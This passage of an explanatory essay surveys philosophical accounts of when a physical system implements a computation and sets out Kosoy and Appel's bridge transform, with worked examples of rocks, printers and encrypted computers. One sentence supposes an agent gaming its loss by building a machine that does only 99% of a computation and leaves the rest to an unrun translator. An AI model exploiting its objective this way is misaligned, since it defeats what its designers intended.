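Complexity theory is hard to apply to S, however, because it describes how the resources a computation needs grow as inputs get longer, and S is one fixed run with no input. As Aaronson says in another context, perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, and any fixed number counts as small in the theory. The agent's designers would therefore have to limit the actual number of steps a translator may take. They would also have to limit its length, since otherwise it could contain a list of all of S's states.

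Recordings can also satisfy a complexity limit. Suppose a player steps through a disc that holds a complete log of S. Reading S's current state off the disc is quick, and working it out without the disc takes as long as running S, so by Aaronson's comparison the player is running S. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata exclude the player, because it would go on to the next entry in the log even if someone altered one component of the present entry. So a complexity limit can't replace his conditions, but it can help fill a gap in them. He needed some restriction on how a program relates to the more complicated automaton that a computer with virtual memory strictly implements. Requiring the translation between them to be easy to compute is a good candidate, because following a pointer to another chip takes very little computation.

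### Integers and popcorn

Manheim, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes an argument from complexity against all three examples in his title. He points out that by Putnam's method a list of consecutive integers implements any Turing machine, because we can pair step N of the machine with the integer N. Hardly anyone would say that the integers from 1 to 1,000 are computing something. The comparison is fair because Putnam's construction uses only the fact that the rock's pieces are distinct and ordered.

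Manheim also argues that pairing Turing machines with integers would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. No program can do this for all programs. When a commenter asked why the halting problem was relevant, he replied that someone has to finish the mapping beforehand, which would take forever for a program that never stops. Another commenter asked why we couldn't consider only programs that finish within some limit. The objection seems right. Putnam's theorem covers finite-state automata over a limited time, and we can write down the first thousand states of a program without knowing whether it ever stops. Manheim doesn't really need the halting argument, since he says the main problem remains even if we know the machine halts.

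One of the comments raises a more serious objection, that the mapping has no physical effect on the popcorn and needn't even be written down. A brain can think without anyone drawing up a mapping, so if computation is enough for thought, the popcorn should be able to think without one too. Manheim answers that the computation took place wherever someone constructed the mapping. He says his nerve impulses take some milliseconds to reach his fingers, but that doesn't mean his fingers are doing the thinking when he types.

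The objection seems to defeat this answer, because on the simple mapping account a mapping from the rock to a chess game exists even if nobody ever works it out, so there may be no other place where the computation happened. But it doesn't affect Aaronson's version, which concerns how much work a translator would have to do, whether or not anyone builds one. That version is also more useful to an agent, which would otherwise have to find out who had constructed which mappings.

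Another commenter proposed a measure for single runs. It uses two strings of digits, one describing a brain for one second and the other describing a sandstorm. The measure is the length of the shortest program that prints the brain string when given the sandstorm string, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints the brain string with no input. A ratio near zero would be evidence that the sandstorm contains the brain's activity, but the commenter expects a ratio near one. The measure works less well for S. A program can print all of S's states by running S, so the shortest program that does so is hardly longer than S. If S is short and the computer's voltages take a long program to decode, the computer would score no better than the sandstorm. Limiting a translator's length therefore helps only if S is much longer than the program that decodes the computer.

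Some readers thought "refuting" was too strong a word for ruling out some interpretations, and Manheim partly agreed. He added that one can point out that something isn't on fire without defining fire. That reasoning is enough to dismiss the popcorn example, but an agent will have to judge much less clear cases.

### Honest labels

Jack Copeland proved a version of Searle's claim about the wall and also proposed a way to block it. *Do Walls Compute After All?*, by Scheutz, describes and attacks his proposal. According to Copeland, something computes if we can label its parts so that a formal description of a computer and its program is true of it. Searle's wall meets this condition if we record a real computer running WordStar and then match the contents of the computer's registers, moment by moment, to states of parts of the wall. Copeland objects that this matching gives the description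 a non-standard meaning. In its standard meaning, a statement of what the machine does in a certain state is a strong conditional, not just a report that a certain label came next.

Copeland therefore accepts only "honest" models, in which nobody assigns the labels after the fact and the right claims about what the machine would have done in other circumstances are true. Putnam's rock fails both conditions. The drawback is that someone has to say what the standard meaning is, and Scheutz complains that Copeland never specifies the language in which the descriptions are written.

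Scheutz then tries to construct a wall that meets both conditions. He treats the wall's surface as a keyboard and its interior as the machine. The surface's state during the first time interval counts as the first input symbol, and the interior's state counts as the automaton's starting state. In the next interval, the interior's state counts as whichever state the automaton's rule requires, and so on. For the push-button lamp, if the chosen input is "press, then don't press", the surface's first state means "press" and its next means "don't press". Scheutz says the labels aren't assigned after the fact, because the recipe covers every possible input in advance. He considers the claims about what would have happened vacuously true, because the labels are defined only for the chosen input.

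This doesn't seem to meet Copeland's conditions. Scheutz fixes his recipe for labelling in advance, but no state of the surface has a label until someone specifies the input. His claims about other inputs hold only because nothing could count against them, which is the weak reading that Chalmers rejected. Scheutz's remark that a PC would also fail in a strong magnetic field is more troublesome, since Chalmers left open which circumstances are extraordinary enough to ignore. Scheutz concludes that we need a better theory of implementation, not that Searle was right.

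He later offered one, which Shagrir summarizes in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. We first choose a physical theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits, which already sorts physical states into types. We then find the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure in terms of those types. The system implements that automaton and others that are no more complex. Under a theory of medium-sized objects, a rock implements only very simple automata, though it might implement complex ones under quantum mechanics. Shagrir objects that philosophers of mind can't choose the theory that favours brains just because they already believe brains have minds. The agent's designers may choose any theory they like, but if they write circuit theory into the loss, the agent will face an ontological crisis again when it stops believing in circuits.

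### Meanings and functions

Other accounts restrict the physical side of the mapping. On the semantic account, only states that represent something can count as computational. So a rock isn't playing chess, because nothing in it represents a bishop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the semantic account probably the most popular one in the philosophy of mind, because it includes minds and computers and excludes most other things.

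Philosophers disagree, though, about what makes a state represent something. Suppose two physically identical systems have different surroundings, one with water and the other with a different liquid that looks and behaves the same. Some philosophers say the two systems are in different computational states because their symbols refer to different things. An agent that accepted this could stop S by changing what surrounds the computer, without touching the computer. Others treat meanings as useful fictions for predicting what a system will do, but what is useful to one agent may not be useful to another. The account also fits computer science rather badly, since the mathematical theory of computation doesn't seem to require that symbols stand for anything.

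The mechanistic account, which Piccinini and others developed, requires a computing system to have a function, but not to represent anything. The system must have organized parts with functions of their own, and its overall function must be to process something according to rules that depend only on differences between portions of that thing, not on what the thing is made of. This excludes rocks and hurricanes, whose parts have no functions. It also excludes stomachs, which do have a function, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food. One advantage of the account is that it allows for mistakes in computation. If a broken calculator shows 12 for 5 + 6, a causal account implies that it has correctly computed something other than addition, whereas the mechanistic account implies that it has failed to add.

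How this affects the agent depends on where functions come from. If they come from designers or from natural selection, a laptop that assembled itself on an empty planet isn't computing anything, even if physically identical to one from a shop. An agent that valued S would then care about the computer's origins, which the agent's designers may not have wanted.

Anderson and Piccinini have since proposed the robust mapping account, which keeps the mapping but adds a physical constraint. According to the description on Tomlinsons' page for their book, *The Physical Signature of Computation*, the physical states must carry neither more nor less information about the computation, as it unfolds, than the computational states they correspond to.

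Putnam's rock seems to break this rule because its physical states carry more information than the automaton's states. In the four-state automaton from his construction, D can follow either C or F, so someone who knows only that the automaton is in D can't tell which came before. But the rock's total state is different in the second minute than in the fifth, and anyone who knows the mapping can tell from that state whether the automaton was in C or F. A laptop's total state presumably also contains more information about its past than its memory does, so applying the rule requires first deciding which physical states to compare. Miłkowski has a different worry in *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*. He is unconvinced that properties that don't depend on the material deserve the special role that Anderson and Piccinini give them, and he would keep mechanisms in the account.

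### One labelling at a time

In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel accepts that every system implements every computation but denies that this makes implementation trivial. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for "the number", you can't answer until you know whether they mean cards or packs. The answer is 52 for cards and 1 for packs, and stranger units would give almost any other number. Counting still isn't trivial, because once someone has said "cards", only 52 is correct.

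Curtis-Trudel says that implementation is relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states into types and assigns a formal state to each type. Putnam's rock implements each automaton under a different scheme. If we hold one scheme fixed, there is a fact about what the rock implements, and we could be wrong about it. Engineers build modern chips with two stable voltages, one near 0 and the other around 2 or 3 volts, so they have good reason to group states by those voltages. Cognitive scientists choose schemes that refer to neurons and firing rates, so those schemes don't apply to rocks.

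The rule sets some mappings aside as irrelevant to a given purpose, but excludes none permanently. Curtis-Trudel admits that there may be no informative general account of which scheme to prefer, and he accepts that scientists who use different schemes may occasionally talk past each other.

For scientists this may well be good enough, since they have purposes before they choose a scheme. An agent whose purpose is to have S run can't choose a scheme that way. If it is free to choose, it can pick one under which the rock is already running S and leave the computer off. Its designers could write into the loss a single scheme based on the voltages of today's chips. Other agents would then agree about which computations are running, but S wouldn't count as running on a computer that used light or in a brain. To cover those cases too, the designers would need a general rule for choosing schemes,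 which is what the other accounts were trying to provide.

### Encrypted programs

The encrypted computer that only a key-holder can read is a good test of these restrictions, because it has a mapping that people without the key can't find. *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* (Mui, 2025) explains the principle behind this technique, which is called homomorphic encryption. We need a way to scramble numbers that lets us compute a scrambled a + b and a scrambled ab from a scrambled a and a scrambled b. If b₁ and b₂ are bits, then "b₁ and b₂" is b₁b₂, and "not b₁" is 1 − b₁. We can build any program from these two operations, so we can run any program on scrambled bits. But it is slow. According to *Frequently asked questions about FHE*, the best systems of 2025 took a few seconds to do tasks like recognizing a face, even on a powerful graphics processor.

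Suppose the agent's computer runs S under encryption. With the key, a translator can quickly turn the computer's memory into states of S. Cryptographers generally believe that no feasible amount of computing could do this without the key, so it would be quicker to ignore the computer and run S from scratch. By Aaronson's comparison, the encrypted computer runs S if the translator has the key, but is otherwise no better than a waterfall.

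Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that the location of the key can't affect whether an encrypted computation is conscious. She assumes that a digital computer can be conscious. If the key is next to the computer, encryption is just one more layer of software, and it would be strange if a company could get work out of simulated people without their experiencing anything, simply by encrypting them. If the key is then moved a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away, no single centimetre should make the mind stop existing. Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't do so either, because what happens to a mind here and now shouldn't depend on a distant event that makes no difference to anything nearby. The mind is therefore still there, though nobody can ever read it.

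Taylor finds this conclusion puzzling because it implies that the mind knows things, such as what it is experiencing, that nobody could efficiently work out from a complete physical description of the world. She sees three possibilities: facts about minds might not be efficiently computable even from the whole of reality, reality might have more computing power than physics does, or reality might contain information that physics leaves out. One commenter thinks none of this follows, and gives the example of a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how it looks to an observer, but even a being that knew every particle might not be able to work out that appearance efficiently, and we don't conclude that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replies that both cases need the same explanation, and that encryption only makes the problem more obvious.

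The commenter's point is enough for a loss over computations, which requires a fact about whether S runs. The physical state can fix that fact even if nobody can discover it, and on Chalmers's account it does. If the encryption scrambles each bit separately, each component of S has its own region of memory, and the key supplies a mapping that holds for every combination of values. The mapping exists whether or not anyone has a copy of the key. The robust mapping account probably gives the same answer, because information in the mathematical sense can be present even when extracting it would take too much computation. The mechanistic account also gives that answer if the engineers built the computer to run S. On Curtis-Trudel's account, the answer under the key-holder's scheme differs from the answer under everyone else's.

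A carefully worded complexity limit can agree with Chalmers. Its designers could require that a translator exist that is much faster than running S and much shorter than S, whether or not anyone can find it. The encrypted computer passes when S is large, because a key is a fairly short string of digits. A rock could pass only by luck, and the chance roughly halves with each bit by which the translator must be shorter than the shortest description of S. With a margin of 400 bits, the chance that any of 10¹⁰⁰ pieces of rock would pass is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

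An agent that wants to prevent T, the program that simulates a miserable minute, can't tell whether a data centre full of encrypted numbers is running T unless it has the decryption key. One commenter suggested that an observer could encrypt a copy of itself with the computation's public key and examine the hidden mind from inside. The public key lets people encrypt new data but not decrypt anything. The commenter later found that someone who has only the data needed to run the computation can't always recover the public key.

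### Two programs in one machine

Some systems pass all these tests for more than one program, and Shagrir describes how to build them. His example is a gate with two inputs that distinguishes three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise in the middle. The gate computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if middle voltages also count as 1.

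This goes further than swapping the labels 0 and 1, because we can mix such gates with others. A second kind of gate gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if either is low, and a middle output otherwise, so it computes AND on both readings. If we alternate the two kinds in a row of four, all four gates compute AND on one reading, but they compute AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. Even when both readings give the same program, it can be in different states on each. With 3 volts on both inputs, the second kind of gate is computing "0 and 0 is 0" on one reading and "1 and 1 is 1" on the other.

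Each reading groups neighbouring voltages, gives every component its own place and would hold for any input. Translating takes little computation, since it only means comparing a voltage with a threshold. Shagrir concludes that one could build a machine that implements both a mind and another automaton of the same size, perhaps a second mind, but he doesn't claim that ordinary objects are like this.

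One of his examples doesn't work. He describes a gate that is meant to compute XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) on one reading and NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) on the other. With 3 volts on both inputs, its output is in the middle range, which counts as 1 on the second reading, where NAND requires 0. Any voltage that counts as 1 on the stricter reading also counts as 1 on the looser one, so the two programs aren't independent. We can fix this with four ranges of voltage, one for each combination of two bits, although one of the readings then has to group ranges that aren't next to each other. A gate can then compute any pair of functions. But each wire now carries two bits, so it is less surprising that the machine runs two programs. Chalmers had already allowed that a powerful computer could run two AI programs at once and so have two minds.

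### One run that contains all the others

In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) makes the much larger claim that a computer working on one input is also working on every other input it could have had. He supposes that a program keeps its input in memory and counts its steps, so runs on different inputs never pass through the same state. If we swap the labels on two of these runs, every transition still matches the program's rule. The run on one input now counts as the run on the other, and because the relabelling covers every input, it also satisfies the strong conditionals.

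He demonstrates this with a program about dividing coins. Two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program multiplies each coin's value by +1 if it goes to the first friend and by −1 if it goes to the second, then adds the results, so a fair division totals zero. Stoica runs the program only on the division that gives the first friend everything, which totals 60. He then applies a transformation to that result to get the totals for other divisions. For the division that gives the second friend the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, the transformation subtracts twice their combined value of 30 from 60 and gives the correct total, 0.

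But the transformation has to add 25 and 5 to find out what to subtract, which is the same kind of arithmetic as checking the division directly. Stoica anticipates the complaint that he is just undoing one calculation and doing another. He grants that the two are mathematically equivalent, but says that he applied the transformation in one step. That makes no difference under Aaronson's comparison, because reading a new division off the finished run takes about as much computation as checking it from scratch, so the run hasn't done the checking. Stoica's own remarks on speed support this. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n coins, and he says that getting all the answers takes a time proportional to 2ⁿ, even though a single run is supposed to contain them.

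So his alternative runs meet the demand for strong conditionals, but a limit on how difficult the translation can be would rule them out. They also fail Chalmers's demand for separate regions, because the new label for the total depends on where all the coins went. Stoica rejects that demand. He argues that if a computer had to have the same structure as the data it processes, no machine could simulate one with more internal states, and there would be no general-purpose computers. This is a good reason not to require matching structures, but it doesn't justify allowing translations of any difficulty, since an ordinary computer can simulate another machine in a way that is easy to read.

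### Living with a few programs

If the designers combine strong conditionals with a limit on translation, a computer that runs S will usually run a few other computations too. One of them is S with the 0s and 1s swapped, which the designers can count as S. On unusual hardware like Shagrir's, the computer might also run T.

A loss can depend on which programs run even if the computer runs more than one. According to Schweitzer Online's description of their book, Anderson and Piccinini hold that physical computation is determinate, but the agent only needs the list of programs to change when it presses the switch. If someone has built the computer so that T runs alongside S, the agent should count both and perhaps look for another computer. This seems reasonable, since anyone with a voltmeter could read T's results off the machine. The same hardware also can't run an unlimited number of programs,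 because a wire with four distinguishable voltages carries only two bits.

The designers still have to decide how much work a translator may do. If they allow it 1% of the computation needed to run S, an agent that also wants to save electricity may build a machine that does only 99% of that computation and leaves the rest to a translator that nobody ever runs.

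## How the bridge transform decides what is running

The philosophers who replied to Putnam mostly kept his mappings and added conditions to them. Kosoy and Appel instead ask whether the physical world would be any different if the program had a different output. They don't look for machine states in the physical world.

Suppose a program P outputs 1 if a certain 300-digit number is prime and 0 if it isn't. A computer on the desk works through P and prints the answer, so the paper will show a 1 if P's output is 1 and a 0 if it is 0. A rock on the same desk will be in the same state either way. As Kosoy put it to Filan, the universe runs a computation when the counterfactuals for the computation's different outputs look physically different.

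One of these counterfactuals supposes something mathematically impossible, since the number is either prime or not. But someone who hasn't worked out the answer can still say what the printer would do in each case, and the formalism requires only that.

### Beliefs about programs and physics together

Let R be a finite list of programs and Σ the set of outputs they can have. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program in R, and Γ = Σᴿ is the set of all computational universes. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. All but one contain mistakes, such as 7 × 9 = 16. Some programs never stop and so have no output, but every computational universe assigns them one anyway. Kosoy says this does no harm, because the agent will never see evidence about those outputs.

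The physical side is a set Φ of ways the physical universe could be. A member can be a whole history, not just the state at one moment. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

The agent needs beliefs about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical one. It has Knightian uncertainty, so its belief is a set of probability assignments. This idea is older than infra-Bayesianism. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed convex set of distributions a credal set. The paper also states that natural axioms about preferences imply judging each option by its worst case over the set.

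Kosoy and Appel change the members of the set slightly. A *contribution* gives each pair a number that is zero or more, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers may add up to less than 1, so one can strike out some cases without rescaling the rest. An *ultracontribution* is a non-empty set of contributions that is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and closed (it contains the limits of sequences of its members). It must also contain every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of its members. The expected loss under an ultracontribution is the largest expected loss that any member gives. Including the smaller contributions doesn't change this maximum when losses are zero or more, because lowering a contribution's numbers can't raise its expected loss.

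A *physicalist hypothesis* Θ is an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ, with at least one member that adds up to 1. For the program P, Γ is {0, 1}. Let φ(0) be the probability distribution over physical states if P outputs 0, and φ(1) the distribution if P outputs 1. Suppose the agent knows both distributions but is totally uncertain about the output. Then a contribution belongs to Θ if there are weights w₀ and w₁, adding up to at most 1, such that the contribution gives each pair (y, x) at most w_y times the probability of x under φ(y).

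### The manifest set

Now suppose there is a 1 on the paper. This rules out the computational universe in which P outputs 0. The *manifest set* α is the set of computational universes that the physical state doesn't rule out, so here α = {1}. If the physical state rules out neither output, α = {0, 1}. Kosoy and Appel count P as running if all members of α agree about its output. A smaller manifest set therefore means more computations are running.

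With two programs, there are intermediate cases. Let P and Q each output one bit, and write 01 for the computational universe in which P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. Suppose a machine prints "same" if the two outputs are equal and "different" if they aren't. If it prints "same", then α = {00, 11}. Each program's output differs between the two members of α, so neither program is running. But the physical world still determines that their outputs are equal. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement, and it is why they use sets of computational universes instead of just a list of running programs.

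The bridge transform turns beliefs about pairs (y, x) into beliefs about triples (y, α, x). Write 2^Γ for the set of all subsets of Γ, and elΓ for the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is a member of α. Definition 1.1 in Kosoy and Appel's paper then says that Br(Θ), the bridge transform of Θ, consists of exactly those contributions ω on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ for which

supp ω ⊆ elΓ × Φ,

and, for every function s from Γ to Γ,

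pr_(Γ×Φ) [ χ_(elΓ×Φ) · (s × id)₍*₎ ω ] ∈ Θ.

The support of ω, written supp ω, is the set of triples to which ω assigns a positive value. So the support condition just requires the true computational universe to be in the manifest set. If the number is prime, no physical state can rule that out.

The other condition concerns reshuffling, and it is easiest to read as a procedure:

1. Take every triple (y, α, x) and replace y with s(y), leaving α and x alone. The symbol (s × id)₍*₎ stands for this step.
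2. Strike out the triples in which s(y) is not in α. This is multiplication by χ, which is 1 on the triples to keep and 0 on the others.
3. Forget α, which is what pr does.

The remaining contribution on Γ × Φ must belong to Θ for every choice of the function s. When ω puts probability 1 on a single triple (y, α, x), this means that the agent's hypothesis must allow every y′ in α to be the true computational universe while the physical state is x. The hypothesis must therefore allow any change to the program outputs that stays within α.

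Kosoy and Appel explain the condition in much this way, but they say the explanation isn't what originally led them to it. Their case for the definition rests mostly on its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to quantum physics, says that using all possible functions s "doesn't feel fully principled". A computational universe is made up of the outputs of separate programs, but s can be any function on whole computational universes, even one that mixes the outputs of different programs. The article adds that its own results mainly need some s to take any given computational universe to any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed. The examples below have only one program, so s can't mix outputs of different programs there.

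One property any such definition should have is that it leaves the agent's original beliefs alone. Proposition 2.1 establishes this. If we apply the transform and then forget α, we get back exactly Θ, so the transform adds beliefs about what is running without changing any belief about outputs or physics. The proof, in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i*, has two halves. Letting s leave everything where it is shows that forgetting α never takes us outside Θ. To show that every member of Θ comes back, we give each y the manifest set {y}. Any s then either leaves y in place or moves it out of {y}, in which case we strike it out, and Θ accepts what remains because it contains all smaller contributions. (With the manifest set {y}, every program is running, so the definition never rules that possibility out.)

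### A rock, a printer and a noisy printer

For the single program P, "P is not running" means that α = {0, 1}. There are only four functions from {0, 1} to itself, so we can check the definition by hand. One leaves both outputs alone, one swaps them, one sends both to 0, and one sends both to 1.

The rock is in state r whatever P outputs. One contribution puts probability 1 on the triple (0, {0, 1}, r). It meets the support condition because 0 is in {0, 1}. Each of the four functions leaves the output at 0 or changes it to 1, and both values are in α, so we strike nothing out. The result has probability 1 on either (0, r) or (1, r), depending on the function. Θ contains both, since the agent is totally uncertain about the output and the rock is in state r either way. So the definition allows "P is not running" with probability 1.

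The printer always prints the right answer. Suppose a contribution puts some probability, however small, on the triple (0, {0, 1}, "0"), where "0" means there is a 0 on the paper. The function that sends both outputs to 1 turns this triple into (1, {0, 1}, "0"), which we keep because 1 is in α. But Θ gives no probability to a 0 on the paper when P outputs 1, so the contribution fails. The triple (1, {0, 1}, "1") fails in the same way when we send both outputs to 0, and a triple in which the paper is already wrong fails without any change to the outputs. The definition therefore completely excludes "P is not running".

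By contrast, the triple (0, {0}, "0") passes. If s changes the output to 1, we strike the triple out, because 1 is not in {0}. That leaves the contribution that is zero everywhere, which every ultracontribution contains.

Now suppose the printer has a 10% chance of printing the wrong digit. Let u be the probability that P is not running and there is a 0 on the paper. When we send both outputs to 1, all of u goes to the pair (1, "0"). This pair is a misprint, so Θ gives it probability at most 0.1, and u is therefore at most 0.1. Sending both outputs to 0 gives the same bound on the probability that P is not running and there is a 1 on the paper. The total probability that P is not running is therefore at most 0.2.

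The following contribution reaches that limit:

| Output of P | Manifest set | Paper | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | 1 | 0.1 |

If s maps 0 to itself, the paper has a 0 with probability 0.9 and a 1 with probability 0.1, which is right for an output of 0. If s maps 0 to 1, we remove the top row. The rest puts 0.1 on each digit, within the 0.1 and 0.9 that Θ allows for an output of 1. These add up to only 0.2, which is why Kosoy and Appel need contributions and not just probability distributions.

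Proposition 2.6 gives the general rule for one program with two outputs, when the agent is totally uncertain which is correct. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, ignoring signs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no state in common. Then

highest probability of "not running" = 1 − d_TV(φ(0), φ(1)).

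For the noisy printer the distance is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, so we get 0.2 again.

Proposition 2.5 shows that the highest probability of "not running" is the largest share of what happens that we can explain without P. For example, we can describe the noisy printer as a device that prints the right answer 80% of the time, and ignores P and prints a random digit the other 20%. It is then right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which matches the printer's actual accuracy. Any two distributions can be split this way into a part that doesn't depend on the output and a part that does, and the dependent part is always at least as large as the total variation distance.

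| System | Total variation distance | Highest probability that P is not running |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Printer | 1 | 0 |
| Printer with 10% error | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two such printers, with independent errors | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Three such printers | 0.944 | 0.056 |

The last two rows follow from the same formula. A second noisy printer adds nothing, because when the two disagree they favor neither output. A third can break the tie. The result depends on how well the physical state as a whole distinguishes the two outputs. A second perfect printer makes no difference either, which fits Kosoy's view that extra copies of a computation don't matter.

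The noisy printer's computer certainly worked through P, and only the printing went wrong. The figure is 0.2 because the hypothesis describes only the paper. If Φ also includes the computer's memory, and the memory always holds the right answer, the two distributions no longer overlap and the figure falls to 0.

These results depend on Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the agent gave P's two outputs a probability of 0.5 each instead. For the rock, sending both outputs to 1 would put probability 1 on the pair (1, r), where the hypothesis now allows only 0.5. The definition would no longer allow "not running" with probability 1. In fact, every contribution that adds up to 1 would have to treat P as running, even though the rock hasn't changed. (An agent that already knows the output raises a similar difficulty.)

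### Where Putnam's recipe fails

Suppose P takes seven minutes on a finite-state machine and ends in state YES or state NO. Putnam would first work out which states the machine goes through. If the last one is NO, his mapping assigns s₇, the last piece of the rock's seven minutes, to NO.

If P's output had been different, he would have worked out a different run and mapped s₇ to YES, but the rock would still have been in s₇. His mapping differs between the two cases, but Φ contains physical states, not mappings, so φ(0) and φ(1) are identical and the total variation distance between them is 0, as for any other rock.

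So the recipe fails at its first step, where Putnam works out the run before he chooses the mapping. His theorem is still true, and Kosoy and Appel's approach conflicts only with the further claim that a mapping is enough for implementation. Choosing the mapping in advance doesn't help Putnam either. If he assigns s₇ to NO before anyone knows the answer, s₇ will be mapped to NO whether or not the number is prime, so no one can learn the answer from the rock.

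This also answers the objection to *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* that a mapping exists even if nobody constructs it, because the mere existence of a mapping is irrelevant to the bridge transform. If someone works out the run and writes "s₇ means NO" in a notebook, the notebook depends on P's output, so P is running. But P is running because of that person's work, and would be running even without the rock.

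A follower of Putnam could build his labels into Φ by hypothesizing that the rock has a hidden property that always matches P's output. But he would then be making a new claim about physics, not just redescribing the same rock.

### Varying the mathematics instead of the physics

In his counterfactuals, Chalmers holds the program fixed and varies the state or input of the physical system, while Kosoy and Appel keep the physical laws in the hypothesis fixed and vary the program's output. The two approaches agree about Putnam's rock but disagree about several of the cases that were difficult for Chalmers.

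One was the box that records its inputs and always outputs 0, which he could exclude only by describing automata as having parts. The transform excludes it immediately because, after the box receives the 300-digit number, its notepad contains that number followed by some dashes, whether or not the number is prime. A real prime tester that also outputs only zeros differs because its memory contents depend on how its calculations turn out. A clock with a dial is excluded for the same reason as the box. An oven timer, for example, moves to its next state regardless of what P outputs.

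Another was the laptop that would crash if anyone nearby made a phone call. The agent now needs only a probability for phone calls, which it would want anyway, and doesn't have to decide whether they are extraordinary enough to ignore. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a call, and a crash leaves the screen blank. The distributions for the two outputs then overlap only on the blank screen, so the highest probability of "not running" is 0.05. If the agent learns that nobody called, that probability falls to 0.

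Idle machinery also makes no difference to whether a program is running. Deleting unused branches, as Bishop does, or jamming idle gears, as Maudlin does, changes only what the machine would do in other circumstances. The numbers that pass through its memory depend on the program's output as before, so the program is still running.

The drawback is that the transform doesn't distinguish between calculating an answer and recording it. A newspaper that reports whether the number is prime depends on P's output just as the printer does, though Chalmers would say that the newspaper computes nothing. This matters less for an agent than it may seem, because Φ can describe the universe's whole history. The agent only has to determine whether P runs anywhere in that history, not which object runs it, and a newspaper normally gets the answer from someone who worked it out.

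A more serious difficulty is that someone may have worked out P's output without running P. Suppose P tests whether a large number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number in turn, which would take far longer than the age of the universe. A mathematician uses a faster test and publishes the answer. If the agent knows that the two methods always agree, it can infer P's output from the published answer. P then counts as running, although nobody has carried out more than a tiny fraction of its steps. By that standard, a clever summary of the simulation S could count as running S.

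The designers can avoid this by making the agent value intermediate results as well as the final output. They can add a separate program to the list for each intermediate result, such as the remainder after the thousandth division, and require the physical world to settle all of them. The fast test doesn't settle those remainders. The internal parts of a computation, which concern Chalmers, then matter through what the agent values rather than through the definition of running.

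### From manifest sets to decisions

The agent's loss function L(y, α) takes the true computational universe y and the manifest set α. The physical state x is not an argument of L, so L stays the same when Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next.

The example of the agent beside the switched-off computer shows how the loss guides a choice. Suppose the simulation S ends by outputting one bit that the agent doesn't know. The agent's decision is also a program output, so there are four computational universes: (on, 0), (on, 1), (off, 0) and (off, 1). The physical state is what the screen shows, which is nothing if the agent leaves the computer off and the output of S otherwise. Let the loss be 0 if the manifest set settles the output of S, and 1 if it doesn't.

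If the agent switches the computer on and the screen shows 0, only the computational universe (on, 0) fits. So α can only be {(on, 0)}, which determines the output of S, and the loss is 0. If the screen shows 1, only (on, 1) fits, and the loss is again 0. If the agent leaves the computer off, the screen is blank, and both (off, 0) and (off, 1) fit. The definition then allows α to contain both, which does not determine the output of S. The agent prepares for the worst case, so it expects a loss of 1 if it leaves the computer off. It therefore switches the computer on, and would still do so if electricity added 0.05 to its loss.

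If we now put the rock back in the room and add it to Φ, nothing changes, because its state is the same in all four computational universes. The calculation doesn't divide the rock's history into steps, so it also doesn't matter whether we divide that history into minutes or seconds. More generally, Kosoy and Appel prove that adding physical detail doesn't change beliefs about what is running, as long as the extra detail depends on the programs only through what the hypothesis already described.

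A realistic agent has many hypotheses, and it matters in what order it combines them. In an example of Kosoy and Appel's, the physical state matches the program's output on one hypothesis and is its opposite on another. We can think of two ways of wiring a printer, with the agent giving each a probability of 0.5. On either hypothesis alone, P must be running. But if we average the two hypotheses first, a 0 on the paper is equally likely whatever P outputs, and the definition allows "not running" with probability 1. The averaging has washed the information away. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, drop its physical states, and only then average the results. Writing ζ(i) for the prior probability of hypothesis Θᵢ, the combined belief is

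Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σ ζ(i) · pr_elΓ Br(Θᵢ).

They couldn't sensibly do it in the other order anyway, since the hypotheses describe physics in different terms.

For each policy π, which is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might experience, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no probability to its code disobeying π. It then takes the largest expected loss among them. With C_π for the set of pairs (y, α) that are consistent with the policy, and ⊤ for total uncertainty within that set,

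loss of π = ( Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_(C_π) )(L).

The agent chooses the policy for which this number is lowest.

In defining C_π, Kosoy and Appel require the agent's code to follow the policy π only on real histories. They don't require this on every history because someone could run the code with fake memories, and an agent that took responsibility for what its deceived copies do could never trust its own memory enough to learn. A history is real if the universe has run the code at every earlier stage of it, and each time the code chose the action that the history records. Kosoy and Appel also require the agent's computer to have been giving correct answers. They call this part of the theory tentative.

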